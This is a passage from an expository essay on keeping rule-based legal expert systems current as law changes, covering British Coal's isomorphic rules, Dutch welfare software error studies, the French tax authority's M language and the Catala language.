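108  =  65 + (1991 - 1948)
```

The 65 comes from section 27 of the Social Security Act, the 1948 comes from section 39, and 1991 is the current year.

If Parliament had lowered the pensionable age for men to 63 and applied the change to this pension, the clerk's figure would have had to drop to 106. A maintainer who searched the rules for "65", "pensionable age" or "section 27" would have found nothing to edit. The shortcut also omits the further conditions that section 39 allows ministers to prescribe, so a regulation that added one would have no obvious place in the rule set.

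Rules that follow the Act keep the three facts apart. With X for the claimant, and leaving out the arithmetic that compares a birth date with an age, they are:

```
category_c_pension(X)   if  over_pensionable_age(X, 5 July 1948)
                            and prescribed_conditions(X)           [s. 39]
pensionable_age(X, 65)  if  man(X)                                 [s. 27]
pensionable_age(X, 60)  if  woman(X)                               [s. 27]
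```

The amendment now requires one edit, in a rule that carries the amended section's number. The rules no longer mention the current year, so nobody has to revise them every July. The program does slightly more work for each claim, and some critics objected that isomorphism was inefficient. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied by quoting "Don't do it", the programming author Michael Jackson's first rule of optimisation.

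Isomorphism makes maintenance easier because each rule comes from one identifiable piece of the source, so a maintainer can go from an amended section to its rules, take them out, correct them and put them back. Bench-Capon and Coenen adopted four conditions from a 1989 definition by Jørgen Karpf. The rule set has to represent each legal source separately, preserve its structure, keep the cross-references between sources, and keep the law separate from everything else, such as the questions the program puts to users. They did not require his fifth condition, that the whole system should follow the order set by procedural law.

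They added that a rule must mean the same thing wherever it stands in the rule set. Many expert systems of the time chose between competing rules by priority, for example by using the first rule that matched. In such a system, inserting a correct rule near the top can change the effect of a correct rule further down, so a maintainer cannot judge either rule on its own.

Their main worked example does not quite meet their own standard. It encodes two sections of the Mines and Quarries Act 1954. Section 86 requires the buildings on the surface of a mine to be in safe condition. Section 87 requires safe access to places where people work, and protection such as fencing where somebody could fall more than 10 feet and has no secure foothold. If Parliament had reduced the 10 feet to 6, a maintainer could have followed the link from section 87(2) to its rule and left the others alone. But the rule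 labelled "Section86", with M for the mine manager and B for a building in the manager's charge, is roughly this:

```
complies_with_act(M)  if and only if
      safe_condition(B)
      and (not workplace(B) or meets_workplace_rules(B))
```

The second condition belongs to section 87, since section 86 does not mention workplaces. If Parliament had inserted a new section on lighting, the maintainer would have had to add a condition to the rule labelled "Section86", although the text of section 86 had not changed. Somebody has to state what complying with the whole Act involves, because neither section does. The nationality program had a similar problem when a provision about legitimacy forced changes to the rules for other sections. Following the text reduces such edits, but rules that combine the results of several sections still have to be checked when any of those sections changes.

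The Horn clauses used for the nationality program cannot express "if and only if" with alternatives in a single rule, so the mine manager's rule becomes four clauses, two for compliance and two for non-compliance. The Liverpool group therefore wrote its rules in a more expressive intermediate language and used a compiler to produce the clauses, which let maintainers edit one readable rule instead of four.

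Marek Sergot, who co-wrote the nationality program, objected that legislation is often badly organised. After years of amendments, an Act may no longer reflect the structure of the problem it regulates, and a rule set that copies it will be badly organised too. Bench-Capon and Coenen agreed that this happens but still advised following the Act's structure. Parliament will probably keep amending the same text, so a maintainer with a reorganised version would have to reinterpret each amendment before applying it. The experts who check the rules also know the law in its existing structure.

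*Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a 2022 retrospective by Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues, cites a 2009 study in which Bench-Capon and Thomas Gordon showed that several different representations of the same legislation can all count as isomorphic. The representations differ in which party bears the burden of proof and in the explanations the program gives. Two careful maintainers could therefore encode the same amendment faithfully and produce systems that behave differently.

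### The MAKE tools

*Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) describes five tools for routine amendments. Bench-Capon and Coenen expected to rebuild the system if the law changed "root and branch". Most of the tools relied on links that the knowledge engineers created while building the system. An engineer copied a passage from the Act or the manual into structured notes and developed the notes into rules, and the software recorded which passage each note and rule came from.

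The jeopardy tool used these links to find rules that a change might have made wrong. When an engineer changed the source text stored in the system, the tool placed a warning triangle at the head of each linked rule, so a maintainer could see which rules to reread. It was also meant to flag rules that depended on an edited rule or definition. The tool was unfinished in 1992, although the triangles worked to some extent. People still had to enter the new text and decide whether each flagged rule needed an edit. The tool gave no warning if a link was missing or if nobody had written the change down, as with the solicitors' new habit.

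Maintainers could browse the rule set with the rule map, a diagram that showed which conditions led to which conclusions. They could trace the final decision on a claim back to the facts that the user had to supply, or go in the other direction. The map worked but was still being revised. The group wanted maintainers to be able to use it to run checks for rules that had no effect because a broader rule already covered them, and for intermediate conclusions that did not lead to any further conclusion. The group had algorithms for both checks, but they did not catch every case.

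A second browser displayed the class hierarchy, which defined the vocabulary of the rules. In the mining example, a high workplace was a kind of workplace and a workplace was a kind of building. Each class inherited the attributes of the one above, so adding an attribute to "building" also added it to every workplace. The browser showed where each attribute came from, to help the maintainer choose the right level of the hierarchy. A version of the browser had been running for some time, but it lacked some planned features.

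Adding a term to the vocabulary could break an existing rule. Suppose the system recorded the cause of an injury as either "machinery" or "fall", and a rule used "fall" to mean "anything except machinery". Adding "chemical" as a third cause would make that rule wrong, even though nobody had edited it. Bench-Capon and Coenen wanted the jeopardy tool to find such rules as well.

The fourth tool looked for contradictions. In a hard contradiction, the rules prove both A and not A, so they cannot all be true. A soft inconsistency, such as the clash over refunds on clearance items, is less obvious. Bench-Capon and Coenen's example has two rules:

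```
P  implies  Q
P  implies  not Q
```

The pair proves "not P", because a true P would make Q both true and false. That is an error if P is sometimes true. Suppose P is "the claimant worked with a certain solvent" and Q is "the dermatitis may be due to work". The second rule reflects an old medical view. When doctors change their minds, a maintainer adds the first rule but forgets to delete the second. The rule set now implies that no claimant ever worked with the solvent. When a clerk enters a claimant who did, the soft inconsistency becomes a contradiction.

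Two conflicting rules are easy to spot when they are next to each other. In a large rule set, the conflict may appear only after a chain of inferences and under a particular combination of facts, and 30 independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a billion combinations. Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that finding every inconsistency might be computationally intractable. Their tools for this were still under development, and they expected the algorithms to detect only some of the faults, which they considered better than detecting none. A check that found no faults would therefore not have shown that the rules were consistent. The check also needed both rules to be present, so if nobody had heard about the new medical view, the old rule would have passed because there was no rule for it to conflict with.

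The fifth tool, rule animation, was for validation. The maintainer invented a claimant or a building, entered some facts and checked the program's conclusions. If a conclusion was wrong or missing, the maintainer could trace the error to the clause responsible, and from there to the rule and the passage behind it. Bench-Capon and Coenen considered this a necessary addition to reading the rules, because the practical effect of a rule is hard to imagine in the abstract. They describe animation of the compiled rules as available in 1992. The maintainer still had to know the right answer for each invented case.

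For an amendment, they recommended removing the old rule, checking for gaps, adding the new rule and then running all the consistency checks. This is reasonable for rules that apply only to the future, but injury claims are about past events. A safety duty introduced in 1990 does not normally govern an accident in 1988. If a maintainer replaced the old rule in 1990, a claim made in 1991 about the 1988 accident could get the wrong answer, for the same reason that replacing the definition of "father" gave the wrong answer for Alice.

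### Does interpretation destroy the match?

Paul Bratley and colleagues at the University of Montreal raised the most serious objection to isomorphism in *Coping with change* (1991). According to Bench-Capon and Coenen, Bratley's group argued that a bare copy of the legislation is of little use, because a useful system also needs expertise about how to interpret the law and resolve its vague terms, and that adding this expertise destroys the match with the text. If the objection is right, designers have to choose between a useful system and a maintainable one.

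Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that in offices like British Coal's, the expertise is also in writing. Clerks who apply vague rules have manuals that tell them how, and a knowledge engineer can encode the manual as a separate source, with its own links. Bench-Capon, Coenen and Dunne (1992), in *Integrating Legal Support Systems Through Document Models*, give a simplified example from social security. A regulation grants extra money for heating to anyone whose home is "hard to heat", and a manual explains what that means. With Y for the home of a claimant X, the rules are:

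```
heating_addition(X)  if  home(Y, X) and hard_to_heat(Y)        [regulation]
hard_to_heat(Y)      if  built_before_1927(Y) and detached(Y)  [manual]
not hard_to_heat(Y)  if  energy_efficient(Y)                   [manual]
energy_efficient(Y)  if  built_by_basset(Y)                    [manual]
```

If the department decides that detached houses built before 1945 are hard to heat, the maintainer edits the second rule and leaves the regulation unchanged. If ministers abolish the payment, the maintainer deletes the first rule. When a home fits none of the manual's descriptions, the clerk has to decide. The program can display the relevant passages because each rule links to its source.

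The example also contains a soft inconsistency of the kind the MAKE tools were supposed to find. A detached house that Basset built in 1920 is hard to heat under the second rule and not hard to heat under the last two. If Basset built any such houses, the manual needs an order of priority for its rules. Keeping the sources separate makes each rule easier to trace, but it doesn't ensure that the guidance is consistent.

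The reply is convincing for expertise that somebody has written down. That probably includes technical instructions and formal policy decisions, which make up 20 to 25 of British Coal's yearly changes. The reply is less convincing for the 30 shifts in expertise. A new medical opinion may eventually reach the manual, but a clerk's knowledge of which solicitors are quick to sue may never get there. Bench-Capon and Coenen also acknowledged that if a system follows a manual instead of the legislation, its maintainers have to wait for the revised manual before they can update the rules.

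Two years after the original objection, the Montreal group had come to agree with its opponents in part. In *Legal interpretation in expert systems*, Poulin, Bratley and colleagues (1993) accept that isomorphism would make rules easier to validate and maintain, and that only this approach offered hope of coping with frequent changes in the law. But they call the advantage "purely theoretical" because nobody had yet built a useful system that was purely isomorphic. They also doubt that one rule can represent a provision that lawyers read in several ways. For example, officials who administer a benefit tend to read its conditions narrowly, while charities that help claimants read them generously.

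Their proposed design stores a rule for each defensible reading. Every rule carries a tag for the reading that justifies it, and may carry another for the provision it comes from. A separate layer of rules, called metarules, selects a consistent set for each argument, so the program can argue for the claimant or for the department without contradicting itself. When Parliament amends a provision, a maintainer can use the tags to find all of its readings. If a court rejects one reading, the maintainer should be able to withdraw that rule and keep the rest. The drawback is that the rule set is larger, and maintainers have several rules to review for each contested provision.

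By this point the two groups agreed that the main principle for maintenance is to keep the text of the law separate from the knowledge of how to apply it. They still disagreed about whether a clerk's manual supplies enough of that knowledge. It may well do so for routine claims, where an employer wants its staff to follow one reading of the law, but a lawyer preparing for trial needs the other possible readings too.

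### After the pilot

The British Coal system reached the pilot stage. Three developers, two of whom had never built a legal expert system, built it in six person-months, including time spent learning the tools. Bench-Capon and Coenen report that the group tried prototypes of many of the tools on the pilot and that the prototypes were "well received". Bench-Capon and Coenen do not report that staff used the system to decide live claims, and neither do Governatori and colleagues, who discuss it thirty years later as a case study in method.

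The published results therefore support the claim about construction better than the claim about maintenance. The six person-months spent on building are a measured value for B in the inequality. The results include no matching figure for m, such as the time a maintainer needed to work through a year's 65 to 100 changes, or the number of affected rules that the warning triangles missed. Bench-Capon and Coenen wrote that a single case could not prove the benefits of isomorphism and that only wider trials would settle the question.

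Bench-Capon later returned to injury claims and changing law in two papers with other co-authors. *Noise Induced Hearing Loss*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues, describes a full-scale application that they built with the law firm Weightmans for its internal use, based on a newer method called ANGELIC. *Accommodating Change*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, examines how the same method can absorb changes in case-law doctrine. The MAKE tools had covered such changes only by letting somebody store a new judgment as a source and link it to the rules.

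## Dutch welfare offices and the rival explanations of the stall

British Coal's pilot could not show whether worry about maintenance kept organisations from using legal expert systems. The experience of Dutch welfare offices comes closer to testing this. Dutch municipalities run general assistance, which is income support for people without other means. Developers twice offered them expert systems for applying the General Assistance Act. The municipalities turned down the first system, Tessec, but many later bought the MR systems, which did the same job in much the same way.

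### Two systems for one task

Svensson (2002), a researcher at the University of Twente, asks why municipalities did not adopt Tessec, a system from the 1980s, even though several studies showed that it could improve decisions under the Act. Its development stopped, while the MR systems were in wide use by the early 2000s, although Groothuis (2006), in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, reports that one of them, MR-ABW, had reached about 20% of municipalities.

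Svensson attributes both outcomes to a change in attitude towards the role of legislation during the 1990s. Svensson (2002) gives more detail in a book chapter, *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, which points to the role of national regulation in general assistance, the professional status of the officials, and the closer scrutiny of their offices.

These could matter. An official who focuses on the family's circumstances and treats the Act as background will find a program that works through the Act's conditions a nuisance, but once inspectors start comparing files with the Act, it protects both the official and the office.

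About a decade separates the two systems, and more than attitudes changed in that time, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of attitudes. MR-ABW ran on an ordinary personal computer and sent a draft report and a draft decision to the official's word processor. Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, point out that in the early years legal information was still mainly on paper and offices were far less digitised. A program that drafted reports and decisions may have been more useful in 1999 than a similar one in 1989.

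Tessec's good results also need qualifying, because Groothuis lists two publications on Tessec among experiments in laboratory settings. A program can perform well in a laboratory and still be of little help to an official with many claimants waiting.

### Who updated the rules

Groothuis says that a Dutch software company built MR-ABW in the 1990s, but not who updated it when the Act changed. The program's database held rules from the Act, additional local regulations, case law and general principles of administrative law. The company presumably revised the national rules for all its customers, while somebody in each municipality had to update the local ones.

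The Participation Act now governs this kind of assistance, and systems in use for it suggest a similar division of work. Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in an official online Algorithm Register. The town of Rijswijk's entry, *Process Knowledge Support*, last changed in January 2026, describes a rule system from the software company Centric that the town has used since 2004. Staff enter the facts, the program proposes an outcome, and a member of staff decides. People make any changes to the rules by hand, and the town says it regularly checks that the rules are correct and current. A regional office's entry describes a welfare system set up according to both national and local policy.

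Centric plans for legal amendments as it does for other product features. Its product plan for local government, *Productbeleid Lokale Overheid 2024* (2024), scheduled changes to the company's benefits software for November 2024 to handle a package of amendments to the Participation Act. The package included higher limits on what claimants may earn and a rule that gifts should not count as means.

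Municipalities are nevertheless unsure who is responsible for updating their systems when a law changes. The association of Dutch municipalities (VNG) published a guide, *Handelingsperspectief Leveranciersbenadering* (2024), because its members regularly ask whether suppliers have to adapt the systems in time and who pays.

### Errors between the program and the clerk

Groothuis also checked decisions that Dutch offices had made with such systems. She compared each case file with a checklist of requirements from the relevant Act and general administrative law. Groothuis and Svensson had already published the results for MR-ABW in *Expert system support and juridical quality* (2000).

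Her other case was IHS, a housing assistance system the Dutch planning ministry developed in the late 1980s. IHS processed 75% of applications without human involvement and required an official to supply data for the rest. It also wrote and printed every decision letter and put it in an envelope, and nobody read the letters before they went out. Groothuis randomly sampled 200 of the 1,031,000 decisions the ministry made on first applications between July 1997 and July 1998. For MR-ABW, she sampled 30 of the 1,145 decisions one municipality made on first applications in 1999.

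| Errors | IHS (200 decisions) | MR-ABW (30 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the decision | 0 | 8 |
| Wording | 16 | 12 |
| Procedure | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **21** | **25** |
| On tasks with full support from the program | 19 | 1 |
| On tasks with incomplete support | 2 | 16 |
| On tasks with no support | 0 | 8 |

IHS made no errors of content in the sample of 200. Groothuis attributes this to the rules, which were complicated but left no room for judgment, so the program could calculate every amount. The result is also some evidence that the program's rules were up to date. The checklist came from the Act, so an outdated rule that gave anyone in the sample the wrong amount should have appeared as an error of content. However, zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 15,000 wrong decisions that year.

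All 16 wording errors came from the program. A few of its standard text blocks left out steps in the reasoning, so claimants could not follow how the ministry had reached its decision. If the sample was representative, about 80,000 letters that year had the same defect. An automated system repeats a mistake in every case the mistake affects, and it would apply a stale rule just as consistently.

The errors with MR-ABW were different, and only one occurred on a task that the program fully supported. The Act allowed part of the earnings of parents with children under five to be left out of the calculation, which raised their benefit. One claimant qualified for this allowance but did not get it, probably because the official had answered one of the program's questions wrongly, so that the program applied a correct rule to a false fact. A regression test would not have caught this error, since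 whoever writes the test enters the right facts.

Five of the eight content errors concerned sanctions. Article 14(2) of the Act listed circumstances that officials had to consider before reducing a benefit. MR-ABW drafted the text of the sanction but did not help officials weigh these circumstances, and in all five cases they skipped that step. The rule set was incomplete here, and officials may have missed the gap because the draft looked finished. They could also have corrected the program's inadequate statements of reasons by hand, but in 11 cases they did not. Groothuis warns that users may rely on the program instead of their own knowledge.

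These figures do not show that MR-ABW made decisions worse, because Groothuis had no comparison group of decisions made without it and one decision could contain several errors. There were 16 errors on partly supported tasks and eight on unsupported ones, but she does not say how many tasks of each kind the officials performed, so these counts do not prove that partial support is more dangerous.

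A German study gives a rough idea of how often clerks make mistakes unaided. Gordon's *Information Technology for Good Governance* describes a test in which experienced clerks in the county of Herford worked out how much relatives had to contribute to the support of elderly people. Two legal experts judged about 26% of the clerks' answers legally indefensible. Gordon's group then built a demonstrator of about 200 rules that answered the questions correctly, although the group had designed it with those questions in mind.

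Later research concentrated on the user's side of the problem. *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration* (de Bruin, Prakken and Svensson, 2003) identified from the literature five possible causes of wrong decisions. All five lie in the interaction between a program and its user rather than in the program's rules or reasoning, so an office that validates only its rule set will miss them. The paper then used a small case study of income support in one Dutch municipality to illustrate how an office could look for such risks.

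### Leith's case against the field

Leith thinks that hardly anybody used the field's systems, and that this was a more basic problem than maintenance. He began a doctorate on the subject around 1981, became a sceptic, and in 1986 published an attack on legal logic programming in *The Computer Journal*, which distanced itself from the article.

Leith's main criticism is that designers did not find out what their users needed. MYCIN went unused when its developers moved it onto hospital wards. Its co-developer Edward Shortliffe, whom Leith cites, later concluded that physicians will not use a tool that does not fit how they want to work. CASE, a sentencing program for British magistrates, never got past demonstrations. Its designer believed that magistrates would welcome help with the rules. Leith doubts that the rules were the hard part of their work, and asks why magistrates confident in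 their own judgment would want a program's guidance.

When Leith and John Morison interviewed barristers, they found the same mismatch. The barristers valued knowing procedure more than knowing the law's content, because procedure told them how to get something done for a client. They worried about whether the client was lying and which judge would hear the case. The law's content did matter in some disputes, such as those over alcohol licences, because two sides with money at stake were prepared to argue over every word. Leith imagines two litigants waving printouts from their expert systems at the judge, each claiming to have won. If the meaning of a rule is settled by such a contest, a program that fixes the meaning in advance leaves out most of a lawyer's work.

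Leith believed that funding kept researchers from noticing this. Britain's Alvey Programme spent £200 million of public money on computing research in the 1980s, including a small amount of work on legal expert systems. Researchers could build a prototype, publish a paper about it and apply for the next grant without having a customer. The developers of Dendral, an early expert system for chemists, even suggested that silence from users was to some extent a sign of success. A member of the team behind Prospector, a program for finding minerals, had to write to a journal to say that the program's reported hundred-million-dollar success had no factual basis.

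These points reinforce each other. Grants let developers work without users, so the developers never learned that they were automating the part of legal work that gave lawyers the least trouble. If nobody wanted a program, maintaining it more carefully would not have helped.

### The logic programmers' reply

Robert Kowalski, who led the logic programming group at Imperial College, answered the criticism in *The Guardian* in April 1987. Marek Sergot returned to the dispute in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski and, by Leith's account, judged the criticism wrong on most or all counts. Leith calls the portrait hagiographic and complains that it lacks an honest account of what became of logic programming afterwards.

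Part of Leith's criticism doesn't apply to the nationality program, whose developers left vague terms for the user to interpret and never meant it for everyday use. But some of the group's other claims were much bolder. Kowalski wrote in 1980 that there was "only one language suitable for representing information", namely first-order predicate logic, and Leith can fairly hold the group to that claim.

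Leith also quotes a 2001 passage in which Kowalski admits that logic programming failed to live up to some of its most ambitious promises. This concession is narrower than Leith suggests, because Kowalski was explaining why programmers had not given up conventional languages such as Java for logic programming. A notation can fail to replace conventional languages and still be a good way to write down the conditions for a pension.

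### Rule products that lasted

The Australian company SoftLaw, founded in 1989, sold rule systems to government agencies. An early customer was the Department of Veterans' Affairs. According to Gordon, an independent audit had found that the department's decisions on pensions and other benefits were often inconsistent, badly justified or wrongly calculated, and the department adopted a rule-based system mainly to fix this. SoftLaw claimed that productivity also rose by 80%.

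SoftLaw's technology also worked for a large body of law. SoftLaw and the British firm Northgate produced Assert, which helped people on low incomes work out which housing benefits they could claim. Assert had about 7,000 rules drawn from nearly 700 pages of legislation. That is about ten rules a page, only slightly denser than the nationality program, but the rule set is fourteen times as large.

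Encyclopedia.pub traces the product's later history. RuleBurst 7.0 replaced SoftLaw's STATUTE Expert. In 2007 the company RuleBurst bought the assets of a competitor, Haley Systems, and took Haley's better-known name. Oracle bought the business in December 2008 and renamed the product Oracle Policy Automation. Oracle released 36 versions between December 2009 and November 2019. Australia's immigration department used the product to let visitors check whether they could get a visa, the British tax authority used it to assess employment status, and the US Internal Revenue Service used it for guidance on tax law.

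Authors write the rules for this product in Microsoft Word and Excel, in restricted English or another natural language, and can put comments beside them. An official who knows the policy but cannot program may therefore be able to spot an outdated rule. The software also runs stored test cases, and since 2018 it has let users pin a particular version of a rule project. These features make maintenance easier, but Oracle's release history doesn't show how quickly the agencies updated their own rules or how many errors they made.

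### How the explanations fare

Legal expert systems that were supposed to do the work of a lawyer, magistrate or other independent professional failed, but those used in mass administration did not. Timmer and Rietveld cite an estimate that Dutch agencies for tax, social insurance and employee insurance redistribute more than €150 billion a year, mainly through automated processes of this kind. According to an entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025, about 80 municipalities used one welfare system. Leith might not count such programs, since he regards a series of yes-or-no questions as at best a distant relative of an expert system. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it makes the failure partly a matter of definition, and welfare programs have to change when the law does under either definition.

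Leith's point about users holds up well in this comparison if the question is who decides whether to use the program. Physicians, magistrates and barristers can ignore a tool they dislike, but a welfare clerk uses what the office has bought, and the office buys what solves its own problem, as Veterans' Affairs did after its audit. Svensson's factor of professional status is consistent with this, as are Timmer and Rietveld's interviews with 15 people from Dutch legal practice and research, who reported that lawyers tended to work around rule-based software unless it saved them time. JURICAS, a system from Erasmus University Rotterdam, moved from professional users towards administrative ones. According to *Knowledge Systems and Law*, its makers designed it for legal advice, but policymakers and managers took an interest and it became a tool for implementing rules in general.

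His argument that law is made in dispute fits only part of the evidence. Barristers see disputed cases, and very few of the million housing decisions made each year can have reached a barrister. In the sample, IHS made no errors of content in its calculations. The argument applies much better to sanctions under the General Assistance Act, where officials had to weigh circumstances and the program could not help them.

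Funding explains why Britain had so many prototypes and so few users, but not the difference between Tessec and the MR systems. Money for this research was easy to get in the Netherlands too, but municipalities there had the chance to adopt Tessec and declined.

Svensson's explanation gets some support from Australia, where outside scrutiny also came before adoption, but a later change in Dutch policy makes it less certain. Since 2015, municipalities have been expected to tailor help to the individual instead of starting from standard provisions, according to a government reply in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2023). If offices used rule systems only because they had come to value uniform application of the law, some might have dropped them after that change. About 80 municipalities were still using one of them ten years later. Attitudes may matter more when an office first buys a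 system than when it decides whether to keep it. The current systems are also more flexible. The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân says in its Algorithm Register entry that staff can depart from the program's proposals throughout the process.

Maintenance alone cannot explain the Dutch pair, because both systems had to follow the changing law on general assistance. What may have differed is who paid. In the inequality for British Coal, m was the yearly cost of keeping one organisation's rules correct. If N municipalities buy from the same supplier, the cost to each is roughly:

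```
m  =  m_local + m_national / N
```

With 80 customers, each municipality pays about an eightieth of the cost of keeping the national rules current, plus the full cost of updating its own rules. British Coal would have had to pay for all of the upkeep itself. Cost sharing is only a possible explanation, because it is unclear whether Tessec's developers could have offered municipalities a similar arrangement.

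Other evidence suggests that maintenance is a serious cost but not always a barrier. Timmer and Rietveld list maintenance first among the reasons early Dutch projects disappointed. Yet Gordon, writing in the mid-2000s, observes that most government programs for applying legislation were still conventional step-by-step code, which he considers more expensive to maintain than separate rules. Governments paid for that maintenance because they had millions of decisions to make, just as France pays to revise its income tax program every year. Bench-Capon and Coenen's thesis is more convincing for an organisation that has nobody to share the work with.

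A program can also stay in use for decades without following the law exactly. Timmer and Rietveld describe research by Mariette Lokin (2018) on systems at the Dutch tax and immigration authorities. Developers often built the rules from models that were not based on a direct analysis of the legislation, and the civil servants who drafted the laws had little or no contact with the people who turned them into software. Lokin concluded that nothing guaranteed the software would preserve the law's meaning.

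## The French tax code, a rule set revised every year

The French tax authority has computed income tax since 1990 with one rule set, which it revises every year. The Dutch and Australian systems also lasted for decades, but their owners published little about how they kept the rules current. More is known about the French rules because outside researchers analyzed them. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko first ran test cases through the authority's online simulator and later read unpublished code in its offices. They describe what they learned in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020).

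### The M language

The tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), writes the rules itself in M, a language it designed for this one task. The French Tax Code has about 3,500 pages. The 2018 edition of the income tax rules had 92,000 lines of M in 48 files. A compiler translates the rules into more than half a million lines of C.

An M program declares variables, such as the boxes on the tax form, and then gives rules that compute a value or raise an error. One rule, slightly simplified, rejects a return that ticks both "single" (`V_0AC`) and "married" (`V_0AM`):

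```
if V_0AC + V_0AM + 0 > 1 then error A031;
```

The "+ 0" looks pointless but matters. M gives a blank box the value "undefined", which is different from zero, and adding zero converts it into a number. Merigoux and his co-authors give an invented tax break as an example:

```
TAXBREAK = if CHILDRENCOUNT + 0 > 2
           then max(MINTAXBREAK, TAXOWED * 20 / 100)
           else MINTAXBREAK
```

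A childless household that leaves the box for children blank gets the minimum break. If a maintainer deleted the "+ 0", the comparison and the tax break would both become undefined, and later sums would treat the break as zero. A lawyer comparing the rule with the Tax Code would have no reason to notice that the "+ 0" was missing. M also rounds in an unusual way. It adds 0.50005 to a positive number and drops the fraction, so 10.49996 becomes 11. The researchers took more than a year to work out how the language behaves.

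DGFiP has published most of the M rules, after many formal requests. Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, shows a passage from the 2020 rules. With letters in place of names such as `FLAG_TRTARDIF`, its last formula is:

```
result = positif(A) * positif(B) * X
       + (1 - positif(A)) * Y
```

The function `positif` returns 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by it acts as an "if". The result is Y when flag A is off, X when both flags are on, and zero when only A is on. A patient reader can work out this logic, but not which article of the Tax Code the line represents. Merigoux and Huttner (2022), in *Catala*, think that only the person who wrote such an expression could identify the article.

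### Thirty years of annual edits

In the 1990s DGFiP wanted to run the calculation twice with slightly different figures, to show taxpayers the effect of a reform. M could not express this, and DGFiP lacked the expertise to extend the language. In 1995 its programmers wrote a controlling program in C, which had grown to 35,000 lines by 2020 because of special cases. This program reads and changes the variables of the M rules directly, so a value left over from one run could in principle distort the next. Merigoux and colleagues confirmed that this did not happen, and suspect that preventing it by hand had taken considerable effort. DGFiP kept the C code secret because it feared security flaws, so nobody outside could reproduce the full calculation.

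The authority therefore kept its rules up to date with the law, but the language they were written in became outdated. The yearly cost m in the British Coal inequality would rise over time here, because each workaround makes the next amendment a little harder and the people who understood the earlier workarounds retire.

In 2022 Merigoux counted three income tax programs inside DGFiP: about 100,000 lines of M and C in one office, 50,000 lines of SAS in another and 30,000 lines of APL in a third. If all three follow current law, three teams must each update their program for every amendment, and a missed edit makes the authority's programs inconsistent with each other.

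The yearly cycle starts with the finance law. The bill for 2026, published by the Assemblée nationale, applies by default to income tax due for 2025 and later years. The law therefore governs income that people earned before Parliament passed it, so the rule's valid time starts before its record time. With annual editions, the authority can apply the new edition to 2025 income and keep the previous one for a late return or an audit of 2024, instead of overwriting a definition that still applies to older cases.

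Parliament normally passes the finance law by the end of December, but the laws for 2025 and 2026 both passed in February, according to *What's new in 2026?* (2026) in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France. The newspaper's *2025 French income tax declarations open April 9, 2026* (2026) reports that online filing opened on 9 April 2026. That left DGFiP less than ten weeks to finish the rules, although its staff could prepare from the bill. DGFiP used to stagger the work by releasing a simplified simulator, with just over 200 inputs, a few months before the full calculation.

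### Tests that go out of date

Lawyers at DGFiP write test cases by hand every year. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko extracted 476 usable ones from the part of the collection they received, or about one for every five of the 2,459 input variables in the 2018 rules. Many of the tests were written for earlier editions of the Tax Code and described situations that the current rules would reject.

Merigoux and Huttner give three reasons why a good collection of tests is hard to maintain. Covering every combination of entries on the tax return would take more tests than there are households in France. Law students learn to apply the law to real cases, so lawyers are not used to inventing unusual ones in advance. The law also changes at least once a year, and somebody then has to review all the tests.

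The researchers first generated tests automatically by making random changes to the lawyers' cases. The 1,267 new cases were too similar to the originals to exercise much more of the program. The researchers then used a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs and favours those that make the program do something new. It found around 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275 that covered the rules much better than the lawyers' tests.

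No lawyer had worked out the tax for these 275 households, so the researchers compared their compiler's answers with the old system's and found a few bugs in the new compiler. But if DGFiP had misread an article of the law, both systems would have made the same mistake, and the comparison would have missed it. The generated households therefore test the translation from M to C but not the translation from law to M, which only the lawyers' cases test.

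The new compiler, Mlang, passed every test available to the researchers. It came with an extension of M that could replace all the handwritten C. In 2020 DGFiP formally approved the replacement, and the researchers expected it to process every French tax return within a few years. It would make the rules easier to edit and publish, but no compiler would correct an outdated rule in M.

### General rules and exceptions in Catala

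Merigoux and others designed a second language, Catala, to deal with the rules themselves. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) starts from the way legislators write. A statute usually gives a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Most programming languages require the reverse order, because a program has to rule out every exception before it can apply the general rule, which therefore ends up in the last "else" of the code.

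An article of the French Tax Code from about 2019 shows the pattern. The general rule gives a tax reduction of 20%. For a single person whose income is above a threshold of €19,176, an exception shrinks the rate as income rises. At an income of €19,500 it is:

```
20% * (20,500 - 19,500) / 2,000  =  10%
```

Catala relies on default logic, a formal system for drawing conclusions that hold unless something overrides them. A default has the form "a : b / c", which means that if a is true and b is consistent with everything known, one may conclude c. For example, from "this is a sale of a main home" one may conclude "the tax-free limit is $250,000", as long as nothing known contradicts "no special limit applies". A new fact can cancel the conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. The version Catala uses also lets the programmer rank the defaults.

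The $250,000 comes from section 121 of the US tax code, which the paper uses as its main example. People who sell their main home can exclude up to that much profit from their taxable income, and the limit is $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. In slightly simplified Catala, with `qualifying_couple` standing for those conditions, the two rules are:

```
label general
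definition limit equals $250,000

label joint exception general
definition limit under condition qualifying_couple
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Suppose Congress now set a limit of $100,000 for homes that the seller had rented out for part of the preceding five years. The maintainer adds a third rule and leaves the first two alone:

```
label rented exception general
definition limit under condition rented_out
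  consequence equals $100,000
```

| Seller | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single, never rented out | None | $250,000 |
| Couple, never rented out | joint | $500,000 |
| Single, rented out | rented | $100,000 |
| Couple, rented out | joint and rented | Conflict error |

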